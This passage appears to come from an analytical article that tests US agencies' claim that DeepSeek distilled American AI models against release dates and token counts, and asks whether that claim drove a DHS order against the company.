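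The agencies write that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the dates and models don't match. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 had already come out in January 2025. The general accusation may still be right, because DeepSeek could have used some of the American models' answers to train later updates to its own models.

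The figure of "billions of tokens" also doesn't establish the agencies' claim that distillation was the "core" of these companies' work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. That percentage doesn't refute the claim either, because a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason.

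Distillation doesn't explain the DeepSeek order very well. The advisory came out too late for DHS to cite, and the agencies accused six companies in it. A government punishing distillation would have had little reason to ban only DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

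Officials knew of the accusation before July, since the House committee had made it in April 2025, and CISA, which helped write the advisory, is part of DHS. That doesn't show they acted on it, and in the passages Bot Mutiny quotes, DHS relies only on risks to agencies' data and systems. FASC's confidential notice to DeepSeek had to name the criteria behind the recommendation, so DeepSeek could help show whether the accusation played a part by publishing the notice.
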